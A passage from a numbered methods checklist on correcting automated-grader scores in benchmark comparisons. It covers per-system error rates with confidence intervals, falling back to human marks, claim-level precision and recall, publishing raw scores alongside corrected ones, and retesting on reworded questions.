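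5. Calculate *c* and *f* separately for each system, with confidence intervals. If either rate clearly differs between systems, don't use a shared correction. If *c* − *f* is small for any system, report the human marks for that system instead of a corrected score.
6. For long answers, report precision and recall over claims, and count errors in the decisive fact separately. Give format and style their own scores if users care about them.
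7. Publish the raw scores next to the corrected ones, and say how many human marks the correction used. If the order of two systems depends on which reasonable method the evaluator chose, report that the benchmark does not separate them.
8. Before describing a lead as greater knowledge or better reasoning, repeat the comparison on reworded and altered versions of the questions.
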